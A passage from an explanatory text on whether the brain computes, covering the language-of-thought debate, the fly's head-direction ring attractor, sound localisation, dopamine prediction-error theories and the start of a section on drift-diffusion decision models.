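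This reply rests partly on what neuroscientists have failed to find. It is a good reason to reject the classical version for now, since its defenders need to provide some evidence for the machinery, but it does not rule that version out. Piccinini also allows one possible exception. People can follow any spoken or written instructions that they can memorise, and he suggests that some neural systems may approximate digital computation at a coarse level when they do so. A pupil who multiplies 14 by 3 using the column method could be an example. Such deliberate reasoning is a small part of mental life, but it is the part where the classical theory was most plausible.

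Piccinini favours a nonclassical language of thought (LOT) with a fairly narrow scope. People's brain activity mirrors some of the structure of the sentences they hear and produce, and many people report an inner voice in a natural language. Grammatical features such as tense have no known counterpart outside language, although people can think the thoughts that tensed sentences express. He concludes that some human neural representations are language-like, at least at a coarse level. They need not belong to an inner language separate from English or Japanese, and ordinary neural computation can process them.

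Large language models, the artificial neural networks behind chatbots, give this some support. Piccinini notes that they handle language far better than older symbol-based systems, although they encode it in continuous values. They show that a machine can process language without a classical architecture, but not that the brain does it in the same way. He admits that nobody knows exactly how the brain processes language-like representations, so his own proposal is a mechanism sketch that leaves out most of the mechanism.

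### The behavioural evidence

Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2022), in *The best game in town*, argue that evidence for a language of thought has grown stronger since Fodor. They identify six properties that they think occur together in many areas of cognition:

- Thoughts have discrete parts.
- The parts keep their identity when they change roles.
- Some parts work as predicates that apply to others, as "bit" applies to the dog and the man.
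- Some work as logical operators, such as "not" and "or".
- The same thought can enter into many kinds of inference.
- The contents can be abstract.

They find signs of these properties in adults' perception and intuitive judgements, and in the reasoning of infants and animals. They grant that the mind may also use images, associations and processes like those in deep neural networks.

Some of the evidence comes from a task with two cups, A and B. An experimenter hides a reward in one of them without letting the subject see which, and then shows that A is empty. People and some other animals choose B without looking inside it. They seem to reason that the reward is in A or B, that it isn't in A, and that it must therefore be in B.

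Piccinini doesn't dispute the behaviour, but he points out that simple networks can perform operations like these without symbols for "or" and "not". For example, two cells, one for each cup, could inhibit each other while both receive the same steady input. At first they fire equally. When the subject sees that cup A is empty, cell A falls silent and stops inhibiting cell B, so cell B fires faster and the subject correctly reaches for B, though nothing in the network resembles a sentence.

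Piccinini makes similar points about the other properties. People can follow an object while its colour changes, which shows that they bind properties to objects but not that they use predicates. The best case for language-like representations comes from language itself, because the logical structure of what people read or hear can affect their automatic attitudes. He accepts that this effect could involve such representations, but they could still be nonclassical.

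Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues propose that people have several internal languages, for instance for music and geometry, which resemble computer languages. People remember a regular series such as ABABABAB better than an irregular one, apparently because they can store it in a shorter form, such as "AB, four times". Magnetic recordings of brain activity suggest that when people follow regular paths around a shape, the brain encodes the type of each move as well as its location. Monkeys learn such patterns more slowly or not at all, while preschool children and adults without Western-style schooling do better than monkeys but worse than schooled adults.

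Piccinini agrees that the brain compresses these sequences. But the results don't show whether the compressed code is graded, digital yet unlike a language, or an actual program. The effect of schooling makes him suspect that practice and language help people build the code.

Lupyan (2023) argues in *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?* that people don't behave as the language-of-thought (LOT) hypothesis predicts. In one nonverbal task, participants had to sort events by who was acting and who was being acted on. About 40 percent failed to discover this rule in the time allowed. The others applied it more readily to typical agents than to unusual ones, which is surprising if "agent" is a role that anything can fill equally well. Children under about five have great difficulty learning categories defined by simple logical rules, and adults find "exclusive or" hard.

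These results are evidence against the idea that people freely use logical symbols in all their thinking. They are weaker evidence against a language of thought that works automatically. A person who sees a dog chase a cat may represent which animal is chasing which without realising that an experimenter wants her to sort pictures on that basis.

Chalmers thinks Quilty-Dunn and his co-authors have made a plausible case for the representational version of the language of thought (LOT) hypothesis. He says that to defend the classical version, they would need to add a seventh property, that the basic units of meaning are also the basic units of computation. He sees little evidence for this property. The same problem arose in the dispute about memory search, where response times fitted both a serial and a parallel process. Behavioural findings can show what information people combine, but several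 architectures could combine it.

### Looking for roles and fillers in the brain

In 2015, Steven Frankland and Joshua Greene used brain imaging to look for variable binding directly. In the first of two experiments, people read pairs of sentences with the same words in different roles, such as "the baby kicked the grandfather" and "the grandfather kicked the baby". Frankland and Greene trained a decoder on activity patterns in small patches of the brain. In part of the left temporal lobe, above and behind the ear, the decoder could distinguish the two meanings. Activity there also predicted how strongly the amygdala, which is involved in emotion, responded to the different events.

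In their second experiment, Frankland and Greene looked at each role separately. Activity in one subregion carried information about who performed the action, and activity in a neighbouring one carried information about whom it was done to, much like the two pairs of cells in the dog example. They compared the subregions to data registers, the places where a computer holds the values it is currently using.

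The experiments are good evidence that the brain assigns roles partly by location, and the link with the amygdala suggests that other regions use the result. But the experiments aren't evidence of digits, because imaging measures changes in blood oxygen across many thousands of neurons and can't show whether the pattern for "baby" is a discrete symbol or a graded one. The participants were also reading sentences, a task for which Piccinini already expects language-like representations.

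Nina Kazanina and David Poeppel argued in 2023 that the cells rats use for navigation can represent the symbols and operations that a language of thought requires. Besides place cells, these include cells that respond to head direction, boundaries and objects. Some cells fire when the rat is at a particular distance and direction from an object, whatever the object is. One could read such a cell as a predicate, "is just north of …", with a gap that different objects can fill.

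Sander van Bree replied in 2024 that the neural ingredients for a language of thought are not like spatial cells. Piccinini worries that the proposal makes the language-of-thought hypothesis too easy to satisfy. If a cell that responds to distance counts as a predicate, then ordinary neural representations are already a language of thought, and comparing them to language has little point.

The navigation cells show that single neurons can represent a relation without depending on a particular object. But a language also needs to record which object each relation applies to. If a box is north of the rat and a ball is south of it, a "north" cell and a "south" cell will both fire, and something else must record that the box goes with north. The rat would also need some way to represent that the box is *not* to the north, or that it is to the north *or* the south, and a cell that fires in response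 to a nearby object doesn't provide either.

### Gallistel and King on memory

In *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009), Randy Gallistel and Adam Philip King reason from behaviour to hardware. They argue that animals' behaviour requires a memory that the brain can write to and read from, and that changes in synapses cannot supply one. They conclude that the brain must use some other mechanism, which neuroscientists have yet to find.

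One of their examples is navigation by desert ants. An ant wanders in search of food and then runs almost straight back to its nest. If it has walked 3 metres north and 4 metres east, the nest is 5 metres away. If it then walks another 2 metres east, it has to add those 2 metres to the earlier 4. The ant therefore seems to need to store distances it could not know in advance, in a form it can use in later calculations.

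Gallistel and King think the strength of a synapse is poorly suited to this, because different experiences can leave it the same. Suppose each pairing of a tone with a puff of air closes part of the gap between a synapse's strength and its maximum of 1. With a short delay between the tone and the puff, one pairing closes 51 percent of the gap. With a longer delay, it closes 30 percent. One pairing with the short delay leaves a strength of 0.51. Two pairings with the longer delay leave

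1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51.

Nothing that reads this synapse could recover how long the delay was, although animals do learn such delays and blink at the right moment.

The usual answer is that a group of synapses can store information that a single synapse cannot. In the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to time movements, different input fibres might become active at different moments after the tone. The animal could then learn the delay by changing only the synapses whose fibres are active at the right moment.

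In 2014, Fredrik Johansson and colleagues tested this explanation on Purkinje cells, the large cells that carry signals out of the cerebellar cortex. These cells normally fire steadily, and after training they pause at about when the animal should blink. In ferrets, the researchers replaced the tone with direct electrical stimulation of the fibres that contact the Purkinje cell, so the input no longer contained a pattern that could mark the passing of time. They replaced the puff of air with stimulation of another fibre after a fixed interval of 150 to 300 milliseconds. The cells still learned to time their pause to the interval. Blocking the nearby inhibitory cells with a drug did not remove the timing, so the researchers concluded that the mechanism lies inside the Purkinje cell.

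This is a serious problem for the view that all memory consists of synaptic strengths. Piccinini accepts that synapses probably don't account for all memory, and cites other evidence, such as experiments that transferred simple forms of memory from one sea slug to another by transferring RNA, a molecule that carries genetic information within cells. He suggests that molecules inside neurons may store information about which genes to express or which cells to connect with. The Purkinje result doesn't fit this suggestion very well, because the cell appears to store a length of time. But one interval in one cell is far less than Gallistel and King need. A cell could hold it as a graded setting, like the dial on a kitchen timer, without being able to store anything else.

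Gallistel has gone further and suggested that each neuron might contain a tiny digital computer that uses RNA as its memory. RNA is a sequence of four kinds of unit, so it is digital in Piccinini's sense, and Hessameddin Akhlaghpour showed in 2022 that operations similar to those in cells could in principle make it a universal computer. Piccinini replies that the fact that something could compute this way doesn't show that it does, and that there is no evidence of the control machinery such a computer would need. He also argues that its results would have to become spikes before they could affect behaviour, and spikes aren't digital. That last point is weak, because a talking calculator's calculations are digital even though it turns its answers into sound.

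Boone and Piccinini object more generally that Gallistel and King underestimate how well the evidence supports current neuroscience. But both sides agree that a classical computer needs a memory it can read and write, and that synapses don't work like that kind of memory. Gallistel and King infer that the memory must be somewhere else, while Piccinini infers that the brain isn't a classical computer.

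Their inference would be compelling if nothing but a classical memory could explain what animals do, but that seems doubtful for the ant. A network of neurons might keep a running total in activity that persists during the journey and shifts with each step, without storing any digits. Birds that hide thousands of seeds and find many of them months later are harder to explain this way, because they must remember many separate locations for longer than neural activity is likely to last. To support Gallistel and King, an experimenter would have to show that neurons can write many different values into their molecules and later read each one back into spikes.

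## Where have computations been found in neural circuits?

Fruit flies keep track of the direction they are facing through the ongoing activity of a ring of cells. Neuroscientists have watched this activity move, pushed it to a new position with a laser, and mapped the wiring around it. This is probably the most complete match so far between a computation and a neural mechanism. The match is nearly as complete in two older cases, the circuits that owls and mammals use to locate sounds and the dopamine neurons that respond to unexpected rewards, but researchers still disagree about the algorithm in both.

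### The fly's compass

A fly can use a visible landmark to tell which way it is heading. In the dark, it has to add up its own turns. For example, turning right at 90 degrees per second for half a second adds 45 degrees. It also has to remember the total while it stands still.

In the mid-1990s, theorists proposed a network called a ring attractor to explain direction-sensitive cells in rats. The network can be pictured as a circle of cells, ordered by the heading at which each one fires most. Cells with similar preferred headings excite each other, and cells with very different preferred headings inhibit each other. Activity then gathers into a single "bump", whose position on the ring represents the rat's heading.

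Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, use a simple formula for the connection between two cells:

weight = *J*ᵢ + *J*ₑ × cos(difference between their preferred directions).

Here *J*ᵢ sets the overall inhibition and *J*ₑ sets the strength of the part that depends on direction. Suppose the network has six cells, 60 degrees apart, with *J*ᵢ = −1 and *J*ₑ = 4. Each cell has a weight of 3 onto itself, 1 onto its neighbours, −3 onto the cells two steps away and −5 onto the opposite cell. A cell's activity settles at the weighted sum of all the activities, divided by six, plus a constant input of 1. If the result is negative, the cell is silent. The table shows two patterns this network can hold.

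| Preferred direction | Bump centred on 0° | Bump moved to one side |
|---|---|---|
| −60° | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0° | 3 | 3 |
| 60° | 1.5 | 1 |
| The other three | 0 | 0 |

In the first pattern, the cell that prefers 0° receives (3 × 3 + 1 × 1.5 + 1 × 1.5)/6 + 1 = 3, which equals its current activity. The same holds for every other cell, so the bump sustains itself without sensory input. The second pattern also sustains itself, and its combined activity points about 11 degrees to one side, so six cells can hold directions that none of them prefers.

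This works only at certain values of *J*ₑ. Noorman and colleagues show that a six-cell network can hold a continuous range of directions when *J*ₑ is 12, 4 or 2.4. At other values, the bump slides towards one of a few favoured directions. Such a small network is therefore sensitive to noise and to errors in its wiring. The fly has far fewer sets of direction cells than theorists had thought necessary, but Noorman and colleagues found no sign of favoured directions in several flies.

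The theory predicts only one bump, which persists in the dark and moves through neighbouring cells as the animal turns. It also predicts that if an experimenter forces a second bump to appear, only one of the two will survive.

### Watching and moving the bump

In *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration*, Seelig and Jayaraman (2015) looked for this activity in a doughnut-shaped structure near the centre of the fly's brain. They held a fly's head still while the fly walked on a floating ball, and the ball's rotation moved the scene on a surrounding screen. A fluorescent protein made the cells glow when they were active. The researchers saw a single bump of activity that moved around the doughnut as the fly turned.

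The bump's shape changed little with the scene. It was about 82 degrees wide when the screen showed one stripe and about 85 when it showed many features, and two identical stripes still produced only one bump. When the researchers moved a stripe independently of the fly's turns, the bump usually followed the stripe. In complete darkness it followed the turns, with errors that built up over time, and it sometimes kept its position for more than 30 seconds while the fly stood still.

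These recordings did not show whether the cells maintain the heading themselves or only copy it from elsewhere. Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, tested this by making the same cells sensitive to light and using a laser to create an artificial bump. As the new bump grew, the original one faded away. After they turned the laser off, the new bump settled at a normal level of activity, then stayed in place for several seconds or drifted slowly. If the cells were only copying the heading, the bump would have returned to its original position.

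Kim and colleagues saw the bump drift through neighbouring positions, as it should in a ring attractor. A simpler winner-take-all circuit, in which the most active cells silence the rest, would also allow only one bump, but that bump should sometimes vanish and reappear far away. In the Simons Foundation's *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation* (2017), Jayaraman called the fly's circuit "the clearest, cleanest example that we have of a neural ring attractor".

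Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues (2017), in *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit*, identified cells that respond to both heading and turning. Some are active during clockwise turns and others during anticlockwise turns. Both groups receive signals from the compass cells and send signals back to compass cells further around the ring, so turning moves the bump of activity around the ring.

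Researchers still had to show that the fly uses its compass. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, moving the bump had little effect on how flies behaved in flight. *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila* provides better evidence. Briefly stimulating the turn-sensitive cells made the bump jump, and the fly typically turned to compensate, as if it had been blown off course. In 40 percent of trials, the turn brought the bump back to where it had started. According to *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, silencing the compass cells also prevents flies from performing a task that requires them to remember a direction.

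Different circuits can implement the same general design. Pisokas, Heinze and Webb (2020), in *The head direction circuit of two insect species*, modelled the corresponding circuits of flies and locusts and found that both can work as ring attractors despite their different wiring. The fly's circuit responds faster to turns, while the locust's tolerates more noise. This is a modest example of multiple realizability, although the evidence for the locust comes from a model. In mammals, many direction-sensitive cells behave as the theory predicts, but Noorman and colleagues point out that nobody has yet been able to measure the connections among them.

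### How the fly adds vectors

Wind can push a fly sideways, so to keep track of where it is, a fly needs to know its direction of travel as well as its heading. In *Building an allocentric travelling direction signal via vector computation*, Lyu, Abbott and Maimon (2022) found a second bump that follows the direction of travel. When they moved dots past tethered flies to simulate flight in various directions, the gap between this bump and the heading bump matched the angle between the fly's body and its simulated path.

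To compute this direction, the brain has to convert movement relative to the body into movement relative to the world. Lyu and colleagues found that it does this by adding vectors, which are quantities with a length and a direction. A row of cells can represent a vector as a wave of activity whose height represents the vector's length and whose peak position represents its direction. Adding two such waves cell by cell produces a wave that represents the sum of the two vectors.

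Four groups of cells each receive a copy of the compass signal. The height of the wave in each group depends on how fast the fly is moving along one diagonal of its body: forward-right, forward-left, backward-right or backward-left. The cells' fibres run to their targets with a sideways shift of about one-eighth of the row, or 45 degrees. Two of the groups contact target cells whose outputs lie half a row away, which adds another 180 degrees. These shifts rotate each wave so that it points in the right direction in the world.

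Suppose a fly faces north-east (45 degrees on a compass) and the wind pushes it to its right, so that it moves 4 units forward-right and 3 units backward-right. In the world, forward-right is 45 + 45 = 90 degrees, or east, and backward-right is 45 + 135 = 180 degrees, or south. The other two groups contribute nothing in this simplified example. Negative numbers in the table mean activity below the average.

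| Position in the row | 4 units east | 3 units south | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| 45° | 2.8 | −2.1 | 0.7 |
| 90° | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 135° | 2.8 | 2.1 | 4.9 |
| 180° | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 225° | −2.8 | 2.1 | −0.7 |
| 270° | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| 315° | −2.8 | −2.1 | −4.9 |

The summed wave has a height of 5 and peaks at 127 degrees, just before the 135-degree position. This matches the fly's displacement, because moving 4 units east and 3 units south takes it 5 units in the direction 127 degrees.

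Lyu and colleagues measured the heights of the four waves and used them to calculate the waves' sum. The calculation had no adjustable parameters, and it closely predicted the positions of the bump they had recorded. When they silenced the compass cells, a bump remained in cells that receive the travel signal, but it no longer followed the landmark.

Lu, Behbahani and colleagues described the same circuit in a companion study, *Transforming representations of movement from body- to world-centric space*. They also disrupted the group of cells that responds most strongly to forward movement, and tested whether flies could return in the dark to a place where they had tasted simulated sugar. The flies still searched, but often in the wrong place.

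The two studies count the connections differently. Each target cell receives some inputs on its dendrites, where most signals come in, and others on its axon, which carries signals out. Lyu and colleagues assume that the axonal inputs dominate in cells that receive both. Lu and colleagues count every synapse equally, and found that treating the two kinds differently made their model less accurate. The wiring diagram doesn't show how strongly each synapse affects the cell, so it can't determine which method is right.

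The wiring also doesn't determine a single way to break a movement into parts. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* includes a model that adds one vector along the fly's body and another across it, and only recordings could show which axes the fly uses. *Neuronal calcium spikes enable vector inversion in the Drosophila brain* concerns another group of cells, which has only two waves. If such a wave flips upside down, the vector it represents turns by 180 degrees, so two waves could replace four. These disagreements are about details and don't change the main result, that a circuit in the fly's brain adds vectors.

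### Locating a sound

If a person's ears are 20 centimetres apart, a sound from directly to one side reaches the nearer ear about 580 microseconds earlier than the other, and a sound 30 degrees from straight ahead reaches it about 290 microseconds earlier. Under good conditions, people can detect a difference of about 10 microseconds, although a single spike lasts about 1,000 microseconds.

In 1948, the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed a circuit that could measure such short times. Signals from the two ears travel along fibres of different lengths to a row of cells, each of which fires most when both signals arrive together. If a sound reaches the right ear 100 microseconds before the left, the signals will coincide at a cell whose fibre from the right ear takes 100 microseconds longer to carry its signal than its fibre from the left. Cells with other differences in travel time respond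 best to sounds from other directions, so the brain can work out a sound's direction from which cell is most active.

Catherine Carr and Masakazu Konishi found such a circuit in the barn owl. In papers published in 1988 and 1990, they described fibres from the two ears that enter a layer of cells in the brainstem from opposite sides. The deeper a signal travelled into the layer, the later it arrived. The cells fired most when the time difference between the ears cancelled the difference in travel time along the fibres. This was strong evidence for both the delay lines and the coincidence detectors that Jeffress had proposed.

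Interventions supported the same conclusion. In 1984, Terry Takahashi, Andrew Moiseff and Konishi injected a local anaesthetic into the cell group that supplies this pathway. Cells further along changed their preferred time difference but not their preferred difference in loudness, which the owl uses to judge height. Sascha du Lac and Eric Knudsen later showed that electrically stimulating a map in the midbrain makes the owl turn its head in the corresponding direction.

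In 2001, David McAlpine, Dan Jiang and Alan Palmer found that guinea pigs apparently don't use the same arrangement, although many researchers had assumed for decades that mammals did. In Jeffress's scheme, the cells' preferred time differences should cover the range that the animal's head can produce. In the guinea pigs' midbrain, the preferred differences depended on the pitch each cell was tuned to, and lay at about one-eighth of a sound wave's cycle. At 250 cycles per second, that is 500 microseconds, which is longer than the delay a guinea pig's small head can produce. Many cells therefore preferred time differences that would never occur naturally.

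Such cells are still useful because their firing rates change most steeply within the natural range. As a sound moves to the right, cells on the left side of the brain fire more and cells on the right side fire less. The guinea pig could therefore locate the sound by comparing the overall activity of the two sides, without identifying the most active cell.

Researchers still disagree about what sets the preferred delays in mammals. When Antje Brand and colleagues blocked inhibition in the gerbil's brainstem in 2002, the preferred delays moved towards zero, which suggested that precisely timed inhibition sets them. In 2015, Tom Franken and colleagues recorded from inside such cells and concluded that the delay arises largely from how a cell's membrane responds to inputs it has just received. Neither explanation requires the long fibres that Jeffress proposed.

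### One computation or two algorithms?

Owls and guinea pigs both compute the direction of a sound from a difference in arrival time, so at Marr's computational level they do much the same thing. Both start by detecting coincidences between signals from the two ears. But the owl's brain represents direction by which cells are most active, while the guinea pig's represents it by how active two large populations of cells are. Marr defined an algorithm partly by its representations, so the two animals use different algorithms. The dispute about gerbils, by contrast, is about mechanism, because either inhibition or membrane properties could produce the same delays and the same final code.

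The two algorithms also predict different behaviour. Suppose a sound on the right makes the left side of the brain fire at 60 spikes per second and the right side at 40. If the sound is quieter, the rates might fall to 30 and 20. The difference between the sides drops from 20 to 10, so a listener who relies on this difference should hear the quieter sound closer to the middle. In Jeffress's scheme, the same cell would still be the most active, so the listener should hear the sound in the same place.

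Antje Ihlefeld and colleagues reported in 2019 that people do hear softer sounds closer to the middle. This favours a code based on firing rates in humans, but it does not rule out every alternative. The inference also depends on how the brain compares the two sides. If the brain divided the difference by the total, it would get the same result for the loud sound (20/100) as for the quiet one (10/50), and the shift would disappear. Dan Goodman, Victor Benichoux and Romain Brette argued in 2013 that comparing only the two totals works poorly for realistic sounds, and that the brain could do better by using the differences among individual cells.

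In 2004, Nicol Harper and McAlpine offered a reason for the variety. They calculated which preferred delays would give the most accurate information and found that the answer depends on head size and the pitch of the sound. Two populations work best for small heads and low pitches, while preferred delays spread across the natural range work better for larger heads or higher pitches. Barn owls use time differences at unusually high pitches, so their code fits this rule. Like Chirimuuta's account of normalization, this explains why a circuit has its design without describing the parts that implement it.

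### Dopamine and prediction errors

A computation from machine learning turned out to describe the activity of some cells in the midbrain. These cells release dopamine, a chemical that affects movement, motivation and learning. The computation, called temporal-difference learning, comes from work by the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto. A system that uses it assigns a value to each situation, which is the reward it expects from then on. Whenever the situation changes, it calculates a prediction error:

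δ = *r* + γ*V*(new) − *V*(old).

Here *r* is the reward the system has just received, and *V* is the value of a situation. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The system then adds a fraction α of the error to the value of the old situation.

Suppose a tone comes at unpredictable times and a drop of juice worth 10 always follows. Let γ be 0.9 and α be 0.2. The animal can't predict the tone, so the value of waiting for it stays at 0.

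On the first trial, the tone has no value yet, so hearing it produces no error. The juice then produces an error of 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, and the tone's value rises by 0.2 × 10, to 2. On the second trial, the tone produces an error of 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8. The juice produces an error of 10 − 2 = 8, and the tone's value rises to 3.6. The error gradually moves from the juice to the tone.

| Trial | Value of the tone beforehand | Error at the tone | Error when juice is due |
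|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Second | 2 | 1.8 | 8 |
| After long training | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| After long training, no juice | 10 | 9 | −10 |

In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that dopamine neurons in monkeys follow this pattern. At first the cells fired a burst when the juice arrived. After training, they fired at the signal that predicted the juice and hardly responded to the juice itself. If the juice did not arrive, their firing dropped at the moment it was due. Dayan and Montague had worked out the theory mathematically, and Schultz had made his recordings in experiments on movement and learning, so nobody had designed the equation to fit these cells.

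The match could still have been a coincidence, or a by-product of learning rather than its cause. In 2013, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues tested this using blocking. If a rat already knows that a sound predicts sugar, it learns little about a light that it later sees together with the sound. According to the theory, this is because the sugar is expected and so produces no error. The researchers used a laser to activate dopamine neurons when the sugar arrived, which should act as an artificial error. The rats then learned about the light too. In 2016, Chun Yun Chang and colleagues showed that briefly silencing these neurons can act like a negative error.

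The wiring is harder to match to the equation. In a direct match, one group of cells would deliver the reward term and another would deliver the prediction. In 2015, Neir Eshel and colleagues found part of this arrangement in inhibitory neurons beside the dopamine cells. These neurons signal expected reward, and the dopamine cells' responses change by subtraction when they are active. But in 2016, Ju Tian and colleagues recorded from neurons in several regions that connect directly to the dopamine cells and found mostly mixtures of reward and expectation, so the subtraction seems to happen in many places at once.

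The equation also describes only an average cell. In 2020, Will Dabney and colleagues proposed that different dopamine cells learn different predictions, so that together they represent the range of possible rewards. Suppose a reward is equally likely to be 0 or 10. A cell that gives equal weight to good and bad surprises will settle on a prediction of 5. A pessimistic cell that gives bad surprises three times the weight will settle at 2.5, where the good surprise (7.5) is three times as large as the bad one (2.5). An optimistic cell with the opposite bias will settle at 7.5. A reward of 6 should then excite the first two cells and inhibit the third.

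Dabney and colleagues found such differences in recordings from mice. The reward at which a cell switched from inhibition to excitation was related to how strongly the cell responded to good and bad surprises. In 2025, Adam Lowet and colleagues reported that neurons in the striatum, a major target of dopamine, represent both a reward's average and its variability. When they removed the dopamine supply, the code for variability broke down but the code for the average remained. Machine-learning researchers developed the idea of learning a whole distribution before anyone looked for it in these cells.

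Dopamine may also help animals learn about more than the amount of reward. Nasser, Calu and colleagues (2017), in *The Dopamine Prediction Error*, review evidence that prediction errors contribute to learning that goes well beyond attaching a value to a cue. This widens the theory but keeps its main idea, that dopamine signals a difference between what the animal expected and what happened.

### The dispute about dopamine

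Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues rejected that idea in 2022. They proposed that animals learn mainly by looking back from important events, such as rewards, to work out what usually comes before them. In their model, called ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), dopamine signals that an event is worth tracing to a cause.

Suppose a mouse hears a tone 100 times and gets 10 rewards, all of them just after a tone. The chance that a reward follows a tone (looking forward) is 10 percent, and the chance that a tone came before a reward (looking back) is 100 percent. In ANCCR, the mouse stores the second number and calculates the first from it using Bayes' rule: 100 percent × 10 rewards / 100 tones = 10 percent.

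Many findings fit both models. Both predict that a mouse that has learned that juice follows a tone will release more dopamine when it hears the tone. Jeong and colleagues therefore looked for cases where the predictions differ. In one, mice received sugar at random times, and their dopamine response to it grew with experience, which standard versions of the prediction-error theory do not predict.

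Supporters of prediction errors then ran their own test. In 2025, Lechen Qian and colleagues trained mice to expect water after an odour and then gave them extra water between trials. The mice licked less in response to the odour, and their dopamine response to it fell. This drop did not occur when a second odour came before the extra water. Extra water lowers the share of rewards that follow the first odour, with or without the second odour, so a purely backward-looking measure should fall in both cases. Temporal-difference models could reproduce the results if they represented the time between trials suitably.

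Namboodiri's group has since reported two results that are harder for the standard theory. In the first, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, trained mice with the same tone and sugar but different gaps between trials. Multiplying the average number of trials to learn by the gap gives a striking pattern:

| Gap between trials | Trials needed to learn | Approximate total time |
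|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 300 seconds | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 600 seconds | 8.8 | 88 minutes |

The mice needed about the same total time to learn whether they had many trials or few. Their dopamine responses to the tone followed the same rule, appearing after 36 trials with the 60-second gap and 3.6 with the 600-second gap. In the temporal-difference equation, α can take any value, so it could grow with the time between rewards, but nothing in the equation requires it to. ANCCR explains why learning per trial increases with the gap because, as *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* explains, the model's memory of earlier events lasts longer when rewards are further apart.

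The other result is that a mouse soon stops responding to a tone that no longer leads to sugar, but relearns the link quickly when the sugar returns. On the backward-looking account, it relearns quickly because hearing the tone without sugar does not change what it knows about the causes of sugar. Only sugar that arrives without the tone can do that. In the earlier example, 10 further rewards without a tone would reduce the stored number from 100 percent to 50 percent.

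In the preprint *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) tested this in mice, using two tones that each led to sugar half the time. One group then heard only the first tone, without sugar, and later relearned the link between tone and sugar within a few trials. Another group heard the first tone without sugar, mixed with the second tone, which still led to sugar. These mice relearned the first tone's link as slowly as they had first learned it, and 40 percent never relearned it. When the researchers suppressed dopamine as the sugar arrived, the mice kept the memory of the first tone.

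Prediction-error theories can explain fast relearning if a mouse treats the period without sugar as a new context and keeps its old memory for the previous one. One such model fitted the results from the two groups, but not the result of suppressing dopamine. Jeong and colleagues then separated the two experiences by playing the first tone without sugar for five days, long enough for the mice to stop responding, before giving them sugar with the second tone. Under the context theory, the old memory should have been protected by then, allowing fast relearning, but the mice relearned slowly.

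Neither side has yet established which algorithm produces both the dopamine activity and the learning. There is good evidence that dopamine at the time of a reward helps to drive learning, and that dopamine activity looks like a prediction error in simple experiments. Jeong's experiment and Qian's do not directly contradict each other, since Qian measured how mice responded under the new conditions and Jeong measured how quickly an old response came back. Both of the recent results in favour of ANCCR come from the group that devised it, so a replication elsewhere would be especially valuable.

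### What the successful cases have in common

In each case, theorists had a precise proposal before anyone found the mechanism. The ring attractor was proposed about twenty years before the recordings from flies, and Jeffress's circuit forty years before the evidence from owls. Psychology contributed to at least two of these proposals. Jeffress was a psychologist, and temporal-difference learning grew partly out of theories of how animals learn from rewards. Neuroscientists knew from these theories what to look for, but their recordings then changed the theories. For example, they needed recordings to discover that guinea pigs use a different code from the one in Jeffress's model.

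Experimenters could also control the quantity they were looking for. They could turn a scene by 90 degrees, delay a sound by 100 microseconds or change the amount of juice, and then check whether activity changed as the model predicted. This control makes it much easier to collect evidence from decoding, intervention and wiring. The fly has the further advantage that its compass cells are few and physically arranged in a ring. These successes may therefore reflect where mechanisms are easiest to find as well as where they exist.

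All three computations are close to sensing, movement or simple learning. The owl's coincidence detectors are only a few synapses from its ears, and their results soon reach the circuits that turn its head. Dopamine neurons receive more processed information, but they are thought to signal a single number, how much better or worse things went than expected. The fly's compass is the most abstract of the three because it can hold a direction when the fly is still and has nothing to see, but it represents only one angle and helps the fly steer.

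None of these circuits appears to use digits. Their signals are graded, as Piccinini would expect, and each circuit applies much the same operation to the same kind of quantity throughout the animal's life. Sternberg's students, by contrast, could memorise any list of numerals and follow a rule they had heard only minutes earlier. A circuit for that task would have to accept new contents and instructions at short notice, which neither an owl's delay lines nor a fly's compass has to do.

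## Where has the search for neural counterparts failed or stalled?

Three well-established psychological descriptions have been harder to match to neurons than the fly's compass. Neuroscientists have found the signal that psychologists predicted for simple decisions, but it appears in so many brain areas that nobody can say where the brain computes it. For colour, they found cells that seemed to fit the theory, but later learned that these cells respond most strongly to colours other than those the theory predicts. For grammar, they still disagree about what would count as a match.

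### Deciding by accumulating evidence

A monkey watches a cloud of flickering dots. Some dots drift together to the left or right, and the monkey reports their direction by looking at one of two targets. The share of dots that move together, called the coherence, determines how hard the task is.

Psychologists explain such decisions with the drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff applied to memory in 1978. A running total of evidence, *x*, starts at zero and changes from moment to moment:

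d*x* = κ*C* d*t* + σ d*W*.

Here *C* is the coherence, κ is how strongly the motion drives the total, and d*W* is random noise scaled by σ. The decision ends when *x* reaches an upper bound, *B*, or a lower bound, −*B*. The response time also includes a fixed period for seeing the dots and moving the eyes. If σ is 1, the model gives

probability of a correct choice = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−2κ*CB*))

average decision time = (*B* / κ*C*) × tanh(κ*CB*).

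The table shows some results when κ is 10.

| Coherence | Bound | Correct choices | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 98% | 0.48 seconds |
| 5% | 1 | 73% | 0.92 seconds |
| 5% | 1.5 | 82% | 1.91 seconds |

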